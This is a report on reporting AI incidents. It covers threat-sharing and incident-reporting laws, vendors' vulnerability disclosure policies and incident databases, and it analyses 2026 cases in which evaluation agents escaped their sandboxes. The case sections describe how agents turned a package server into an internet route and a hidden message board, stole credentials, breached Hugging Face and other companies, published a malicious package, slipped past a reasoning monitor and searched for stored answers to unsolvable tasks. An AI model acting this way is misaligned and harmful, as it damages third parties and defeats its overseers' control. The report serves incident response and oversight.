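The playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a law often called "CISA 2015" but separate from the agency CISA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act lets companies share threat information with the government and with one another. The Act protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share as it prescribes.

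The Act is in force until 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025. In February 2026 Congress renewed it until the end of that September and backdated the renewal to the date of the lapse (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap funding law then extended it to December. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

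A long-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law has support from both parties but is stuck in the Senate. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support one without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

The lapses seem to have had a modest effect, though nobody has published a count. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) says the 2025 lapse had a limited effect on actual sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but that the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. His members had already committed to sharing, so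 he would probably see less of the damage than others. A security executive quoted in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) says some organisations stopped sharing entirely until the protections returned.

Daniel thinks the Act's existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would like Congress to add terms such as "distillation attacks", a form of model extraction. Because the Act concerns cyber threats, it is less likely to protect a company that shares details of an agent's malfunction when no attacker was involved. Such a company should get legal advice first.

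The playbook remains a usable template, and NIST was still using its definition in May 2026. An organisation should check that the Act is still in force on the day it shares anything. It may also receive less information in return than it would have in early 2025. Daniel says CISA has been issuing fewer alerts, which he attributes to cuts in staff and funding.

### Legal duties to report

The EU AI Act calls developers "providers" and system operators "deployers". The table uses this report's terms and gives the position in mid-November 2026.

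| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident linked to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Postponed in practice |
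| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
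| EU NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Mainly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Significant cybersecurity incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month after the notification | National response team or authority | Applies through national laws |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | The organisation that controls the data | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Applies since 2018 |
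| US critical-infrastructure rule (CIRCIA) | Larger organisations in 16 sectors | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | CISA | Not in force |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an AI system failure that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

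The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Developers that sign this voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. The code asks for an initial report within 2 days for critical infrastructure disruption, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then asks for an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

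The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the AI Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so in practice it should start to apply on the same dates. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55.

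Once Article 73 applies, an operator that identifies a serious incident must first tell the developer, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Until it has informed the authorities, the developer must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Teams should therefore plan to contain an incident by removing access, which leaves the model and its data unchanged.

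California's law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
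- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's definition is similar, but its deadline is much shorter. A developer covered by both laws should plan around New York's 72 hours.

CISA sent the final rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk. Its final wording and start date remain unknown. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule will probably take effect in early 2027 and cover companies that are too large to count as small businesses, plus some smaller ones, in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

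### The duties applied to an invented incident

Suppose an energy company with 2,000 staff supplies homes in Germany and Texas. Its AI customer-support agent runs on a model rented from a large US developer. An attacker hides an instruction in an email to the company, and the agent sends the attacker the billing records of 300 customers. It also issues €40,000 in credits that aren't due. The power supply isn't affected. Staff confirm the leak at 09:00 on Monday.

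| Rule | Must anyone report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, for the German customers, because criminals could use the records for fraud | Thursday 09:00 |
| NIS2 | Probably. The company is in a listed sector, but has to judge whether the leak could cause considerable damage | Warning by Tuesday 09:00, notification by Thursday 09:00 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No. An ordinary customer-support agent is not a high-risk system, so this will still be true after 2027 | None |
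| AI Act, Article 55 | Only the model's developer could have this duty, and it may never hear of the leak | Without undue delay |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No. Nobody is hurt, and the loss is far too small | None |
| CIRCIA | Not yet. Once the rule is in force, it depends on whether the loss of confidentiality is substantial | Thursday 09:00, if it applied |

US state laws may also require the company to notify customers in Texas. The reports it is likely to have to file all fall under general data and cybersecurity law, not rules written for AI. The NIS2 final report has to describe the likely root cause, but it isn't due until a month after the notification. Until then, the authorities may not know that the cause was a planted instruction unless the company chooses to tell them.

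Small changes to the facts would leave nothing to report:

- A filter blocks the agent's email before it leaves, and staff cancel the credits. The playbook's definition still covers the event, because it includes imminent harm. CIRCIA requires that an incident "actually jeopardizes" a system or its information, so the blocked email probably wouldn't qualify. NIS2 lets organisations report near-misses but doesn't require it.
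- The agent issues the same €40,000 by repeating credits after late confirmations, with no attacker. The company loses just as much, but probably has no duty to report under any rule in the table. The event also falls outside the playbook's definition.

The AI-specific laws also have gaps. If someone steals a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft doesn't meet the first part of California's definition, but the EU code of practice asks for a report within five days. A developer could therefore have to report a theft in California to the EU but not to the state.

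### Disclosing a vulnerability to someone who can fix it

In the invented case, the energy company should also tell the agent's supplier how the hidden instruction worked. Security researchers also report flaws to suppliers, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak. A supplier can invite such reports through a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what people may test and where to send the results. It can also pay for valid reports through a bug bounty programme.

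Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle these reports. They chose the vendors from product lists by the market research company Gartner, then searched bounty platforms, the vendors' own websites and the standard files in which sites publish a security contact. The sample included model developers, makers of generative AI applications and suppliers of tools for building models. It left out companies that only add a chatbot to their website, so it doesn't represent everyone who deploys AI.

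The study found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the vendors (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI issues in their policies. Vendors may still accept reports of AI issues that their policies don't mention. The policy for the coding tool Cursor didn't mention AI, but the company had fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code.

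For the vendors that did mention AI, the researchers counted how often policies accepted or excluded each type of issue:

| Issue | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false output) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

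The counts are small, so one or two policies could noticeably change a percentage, but the pattern is clear. Vendors accept reports that describe a familiar security breach and often reject those that describe bad content. A researcher who writes "prompt injection exposes another customer's invoices" is therefore more likely to have the report accepted than one who writes only "jailbreak".

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding issues. Eight said that the reports showed too little impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, and five that the results couldn't be reproduced reliably. Google noted that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and OpenAI argued that model safety problems can't be fixed one at a time like ordinary bugs. These are fair reasons not to pay a bounty for every bad answer, but vendors should still provide a way to report one. Eight vendors, including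 OpenAI, offered a separate unpaid channel.

Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents involving 47 of the vendors, taken from a public database and running to the end of 2024. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Model theft and adversarial examples, which several large vendors emphasised in their policies, each made up less than 10%.

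This mismatch doesn't prove that vendors have the wrong priorities, because the database relies heavily on news coverage and journalists can see an offensive answer more easily than a stolen model. Vendors may also fix security flaws before anyone exploits them, in which case good disclosure would reduce the number of security incidents. The comparison better supports the researchers' proposal that vendors should track content problems through a dedicated channel, whether or not they pay for reports.

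It can also be hard to work out whom to tell, because a flaw in an application may come from another company's model, and the person who finds the flaw may not know which model the application uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward such reports or name the AI services they depend on. Operators should ask for this in their contracts. If a vendor has no contact address or doesn't answer, CISA and other national cyber agencies can help coordinate the disclosure.

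Anyone who tests a system should first check whether its policy has a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI had one, compared with 18% of those that did not.

### Mandatory reporting and voluntary sharing compared

The United States long relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) explains that Congress moved towards mandatory reporting after major attacks, including those on the software company SolarWinds and the fuel company Colonial Pipeline. Under a voluntary system, an agency that receives few reports can't tell whether there were few attacks or companies didn't report them, and companies embarrassed by an incident have the most reason not to report it.

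Defenders of voluntary sharing reply that mandatory reporting makes companies less candid. A company that fears a fine may have its lawyers write the report and leave out anything the form doesn't require. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State told Alger that the 2015 Act encourages openness partly by barring regulators from using shared data in enforcement, and contrasted it with the EU's strict mandatory rules. The incentive he describes is real, though his company has an interest in the free flow of threat data.

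Legislators can reduce this problem without making reports optional. California exempts its critical safety incident reports from the state's public records law, and Congress limited how regulators can use CIRCIA reports. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a bill that would go further and create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board would have no enforcement powers, and nobody would face liability because of its findings. It could examine causes in more depth than a company can in its first 72 hours.

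The burden is harder to dismiss, because the energy company could owe two EU reports by Thursday morning and, in future, a third to CISA on the same facts, while the people writing them are still trying to contain the incident. Companies commenting on the proposed CIRCIA rule asked for fewer duplicate reports and clearer definitions. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says "a lot of attention" went into fitting the rule to existing requirements. National Law Review expects an exception for companies that report to another federal agency that has an agreement with CISA. Nobody can judge how well this will work until the government publishes the final text.

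Neither approach produces much learning if information flows only one way. The US Treasury's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is meant to bring companies and agencies together to find and fix vulnerabilities quickly. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) say Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 Act's protections. If those protections lapse in December, companies may hold back the technical details others most need.

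The stronger case is for using both compulsory and voluntary reporting, for different events. Companies should have to file a short report on severe harm, because authorities need to know about it even when the company would prefer not to disclose it. Near-misses and new attack techniques are too numerous and too hard to define for a strict reporting duty, so a protected voluntary channel suits them better. Malfunctions with no attacker also need a channel, and the 2015 Act would have to change to protect companies that report them.

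## How detection and response ran in three incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their agents had entered other organisations' live systems without permission. In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal, and in July OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models broke into companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Meta and Google have had similar breaches in tests.

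### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. They had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how the agents turned this server into a route to the internet and a message board for sharing notes and credentials. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

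| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI found the compromise, rebuilt the server and resumed cyber evaluations |
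| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI did not detect this |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, probably on or after 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face published a disclosure; OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the evaluation |
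| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, told Hugging Face and then the public |

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face's production systems. The team that saw the forbidden internet access in May could have prompted a wider investigation. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the server as a message board and a way into other parts of the network, yet the evaluation continued. Hacking was the agents' assigned task, which may have made an alert about hacking easy to dismiss. NCSC and CISA's advice to train responders for AI incidents addresses this problem, because the responders had to judge whether the hacking was still part of the test.

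The third chance came on 5 July. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the server's developer, JFrog. These were standard steps, but OpenAI repaired the server without dealing with the agents' behaviour. Some agents had been trained while the message board existed, and on 8 July they found a new way to leave notes on the rebuilt server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier. Keeping the evaluation suspended until somebody understood the agents' behaviour would probably have prevented the breach.

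OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI finally raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but the alert concerned agents attacking its own infrastructure, which played no part in the Hugging Face breach. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and took control of an underlying machine. A tested way to shut down the whole evaluation might have prevented some of this.

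The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and had also seen the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package server. These matches connected the two investigations. OpenAI notified Hugging Face the same day, the fastest notification in the three cases, though Hugging Face had already closed the routes the agents used to get in.

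Full containment took longer. OpenAI shut down all work with the family of research models by 23 July, stopped training and running the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July found another version still in use. The Coalition for Secure AI advises keeping an inventory of models, which would have helped.

### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used an LLM to sort security alerts and found the intrusion by linking several of them. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also told users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. These ordinary incident-response steps worked even though Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack or which model the agents used.

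The agents went from running their first command on a Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face then improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been too slow.

Hugging Face also had a problem that the official guidance does not address. It wanted to use LLMs to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the logs contained real attack commands, and commercial providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs on its own systems. Other operators can prepare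 by choosing a model they can run themselves and testing it on old logs before an incident. They should still run it in isolation, like any other AI forensic tool.

The damage to customers seems to have been limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later finding that the agents accessed the content of only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the evaluations. OpenAI says the agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's own private code repositories.

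The legal consequences are less clear. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Schneier asks why the United States is not prosecuting OpenAI under its computer crime law, and compares the case with the Morris Worm, an earlier experiment that escaped its author's control. The breach meets the US agencies' definition of a cybersecurity incident regardless of intent.

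### OpenAI's explanation and changes

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. These 198 make up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't find an answer looked for one elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might store it. Looking for stored answers is specification gaming, which a threat model for the evaluation could have included.

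OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes and placed two separate layers of network controls around high-risk work. It had monitored models' written reasoning mainly in internal coding agents, and is now extending that monitoring. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying, and to page them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a substantial change from June, when the evaluation kept running because responders saw no need to stop it.

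OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been early enough to prevent it if someone had acted on the page, but the June alert shows that a response can't be assumed.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers events from 26 June to 13 July, before the alert of 19 July, so the account of OpenAI's response after that alert comes mainly from the company's own report.

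### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn what its agent had done and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on which day in August it found out. The second delay is harder to excuse. Finding out which files an agent opened and why can take weeks, but a developer can first send a short warning with the date and the portal's address and add details later. Until OpenAI warned the government, government staff had no reason to search their logs for the agent or check what the files contained.

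ASD's ACSC advises operators to monitor agents and limit their access, and either measure might have caught the agent in June. The guidance offers much less on how to tell an outside organisation that one's own agent has been in its systems. Most of the reporting duties described in the previous section fall either on the organisation that was attacked or, only after severe harm, on a developer, and an attacked organisation can't meet its reporting deadlines if it doesn't know about the incident.

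The usual route for reporting a software flaw doesn't fit this situation well either. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* invites the public to report weaknesses in its online services, including Medicare, but asks them not to test or try to access the systems. It directs reports of cyberattacks to ASD. A developer whose agent has already opened files would be reporting both the unauthorised access and any weakness that allowed it, so the developer should contact the affected agency and the national cyber agency together.

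### Anthropic's evaluations, January to July 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

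- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems.
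- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic moved quickly once the review began on 23 July. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day, before it knew how many incidents there were. Stopping them first follows the advice to contain an incident before finding its cause. Anthropic identified all three incidents by 24 July, notified Irregular and the three victims on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. One victim hadn't responded by then. A warning like this is more likely to reach someone who can act on it if the organisation publishes a security contact and monitors it.

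Detection was much worse. Anthropic missed the earliest of the three incidents, which dates from April, for about three months. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic calls the review proactive, which is fair because no victim had complained, but it began only after a competitor's news. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

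Anthropic and Irregular did not take the basic step of testing whether the environment was really offline. The UK Code asks system operators to get assurance from outside parties, and a developer that hires an evaluator should do the same. Anthropic had kept its transcripts, though, so it could still search them for incidents months later.

Casar also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed. Scanning them revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage checked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. Anthropic says this search found the same four incidents and no others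 of similar or worse severity. The result is reassuring, but it depends on the first stage, which excluded 98% of the transcripts.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It reasoned that Claude had been told it was in a simulation and believed this. After further tests, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own statements about what it believed.

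Investigators restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. With clearer evidence that the environment was real, the model was more willing to acknowledge possible harm but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes its models' conduct to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The internal model's decision to stop, which the July account cited as a hopeful sign, may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most replays.

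The account of the damage changed too. In July, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to production data. The later assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Companies should still publish early, since victims and other developers need the warning, but label the cause and extent as provisional. Readers should look for a later version before relying on a first account.

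According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine such incidents in depth, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight-week investigation by METR, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

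### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations, briefly paused internal ones, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic then added a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

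- run tests without internet access by default, and check the configuration before every evaluation
- have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision, before the real test
- confirm that each task can be solved
- state which systems and actions are allowed
- monitor each run live and end it if the model goes beyond its scope

Boundaries in prompts should now be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A claim can be false, as it was here, and a model that discovers this has no rule against using the connection. An instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open, although a model may disobey it.

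The requirement that tasks be solvable also addresses the problem OpenAI found in ExploitGym. It is one of the more useful additions to the official guidance, and it applies outside testing. An operator that asks an agent to retrieve a file should give the agent an acceptable way to report that it can't reach the file.

Monitoring a model's reasoning has limits. When Anthropic ran its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The live blocking monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. OpenAI's claim about its own monitoring may still be correct, since its agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But a monitor that also checks network connections doesn't have to rely on the model's account.

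### The three cases compared

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 11 July | 18 June | April for the earliest of the first three; January for the fourth |
| Detection | Hugging Face: probably 13–16 July. OpenAI: alert on 19 July, link made on 20 July | August | 23–24 July; fourth found in August or later |
| Who detected it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
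| Containment | Hugging Face: by 16 July. OpenAI: 19–29 July | Date unclear | 23 July |
| Notification of the victim | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July for the first three |
| Publication | Hugging Face: 16 July. OpenAI: 21 July | By October | 30 July; fourth disclosed later |
| Developer's delay before detection | 9 days | 44 to 74 days | About 3 months; at least 6 months for the fourth |
| Delay from detection to notification | Same day | 10 to 40 days | 3 days |

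The nine-day figure for OpenAI depends on where the count begins. Its agents first used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May, in an unrelated training run, and reached the internet on 8 July, during the July evaluations. Counting from 13 May, the delay before the alert was 67 days. Anyone comparing response times across incidents should check whether each company counted from the first forbidden act or from the first serious damage.

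In all three cases, agents could reach live systems, but the faults differed. OpenAI had blocked the internet in its evaluations, and its agents got around the block through a supporting service. Anthropic's partner had left the connection open. The Medicare agent could reach a live government portal, though it isn't clear whether anyone meant it to have internet access. Checking the configuration would have fixed Anthropic's problem but not OpenAI's, which required a stronger sandbox. Neither remedy would have helped in AISI's test of July 2026, because the access was deliberate. Those agents needed enforced limits on which sites they could contact.

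The developers detected all three incidents late, but others involved were faster. Hugging Face noticed within days, and PyPI's security systems removed the Mythos 5 package within about an hour, without anyone knowing that an AI evaluation had produced it. OpenAI had relevant alerts weeks before the breach but failed mainly in judging and escalating them, so it needed clearer rules about who must stop a run before it needed more alerts. More alerts would help a company in Anthropic's position, because Anthropic mostly wasn't looking.

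Hugging Face found out before the developer did, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything, and OpenAI knew about the Medicare access before it told the government. Victims may depend on the developer to tell them, so the delay between detection and notification is especially important. Hugging Face and the victims in Anthropic's case heard within three days of detection, which is comparable to the 72-hour deadlines in several reporting laws.

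Publication also helped other organisations detect incidents. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July gave OpenAI something to compare with its own evidence on 20 July. OpenAI's announcement the next day prompted Anthropic's review, which led to warnings for companies that were unaware of any incident. If Hugging Face had not published its disclosure, some of these incidents might still be unknown. This is stronger evidence for public reporting than the general case for sharing information, but it comes from a single chain of events.

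These cases are a poor guide to how ordinary operators perform because they involve developers' test or internal systems. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents, models were also attempting hacking tasks without their usual safeguards. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, its normal product settings could reduce the tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says its release safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, but its later tests found that one of them, the classifier for autonomous coding, would have caught only two of the three main incidents.

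Few ordinary operators publish accounts like these, and many would struggle to write one. Anthropic could search months of stored transcripts, and OpenAI could reconstruct events to the minute. A company that rents an agent and deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost all record of an intrusion like January's by the time a developer told it to look.

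## What incident databases and vulnerability records show

Public databases of AI incidents have grown quickly, but few entries in the largest ones describe an attack on an AI system. The totals also depend heavily on who looks for incidents and who reports them, so they are weak evidence that attacks on AI are increasing, although writers often cite them for this.

### How each source works

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, is the best-known general collection of AI incidents. Its entries include an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian and a facial-recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest. The database counts each alleged harm or near-harm as one incident, however many news reports describe it.

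The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to gather news articles and classify the events they report. An event counts as an incident if an AI system led to harm and as a hazard if harm could plausibly have followed.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents that are already in the AI Incident Database. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, also takes its yearly incident count from that database. Agreement among the three sources is therefore not independent confirmation.

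Two other sources focus on security. MITRE ATLAS publishes case studies of attacks on AI. In September 2024, MITRE also launched a site for sharing anonymized technical data about incidents (MITRE, 2024). The CVE list gives an identifier to each publicly known vulnerability in a product, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak. A CVE record shows that a weakness exists, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

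| Source | What it admits | Who submits | Who classifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near-harms involving AI | Anyone, usually with a news report | Editors, with optional labels from several taxonomies |
| OECD monitor | Harms, and events that could have led to harm | Mainly software that collects news | Software |
| MIT tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database | Nobody separately | A language model |
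| ATLAS case studies | Attacks on AI systems, including demonstrations | Security teams, companies and researchers | MITRE |
| CVE records | Vulnerabilities in particular products | Researchers and vendors | Numbering authorities, often the vendor itself |

In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed these sources for the telecoms company Orange. They found that almost every entry in the AI Incident Database has a title, date and description, but that volunteers fill in optional fields, such as the attacker's intent, inconsistently. Searching the intent field for deliberate attacks therefore misses any that nobody labelled.

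### Totals and trends

By March 2026 the AI Incident Database contained 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to MIT tracker figures cited by Krawczyk and colleagues. That is about four reports per incident, so counting reports as incidents would overstate the total fourfold. Stanford's 2026 AI Index counted 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024.

ATLAS is much smaller. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, found 15 case studies in it. By October 2025 it had 33, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), an increase of 120% in a little over three years. In May 2026, MITRE (2026) reported that it had made case studies easier for outsiders to propose and had begun releasing monthly updates. If the count now grows faster, the easier process may be part of the reason, so the count alone won't show whether attacks have also become more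 common.

The AI Vulnerability Database, a smaller project that relies on contributors, shows how misleading such a trend can be. When Krawczyk and colleagues checked it in March 2026, it listed 13 vulnerabilities for 2022, 27 for 2023 and none for later years. Researchers found flaws in AI systems after 2023, but contributors weren't adding them to the database.

### How few general incidents are attacks

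Two related studies searched the AI Incident Database for attacks. Tidjon and Khomh used the keyword "attack" and kept 60 records from 2018 to 2022 after removing duplicates. One record described a military drone that attacked soldiers in Libya. The researchers could identify a tactic or technique from ATLAS or ATT&CK in only 13 of the 60 records, and merged similar ones to leave eight.

Even among those eight, only three involve an attack on an AI system, judging by their titles and descriptions. Two are about experiments on Tesla's Autopilot, and the third concerns poachers who evaded a wildlife park's high-tech security and killed four rhinos. Most of the other five describe people using technology against other people, such as fraudsters who cloned a company director's voice to steal $35 million. One describes the theft of $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, through a flaw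 in ordinary program code.

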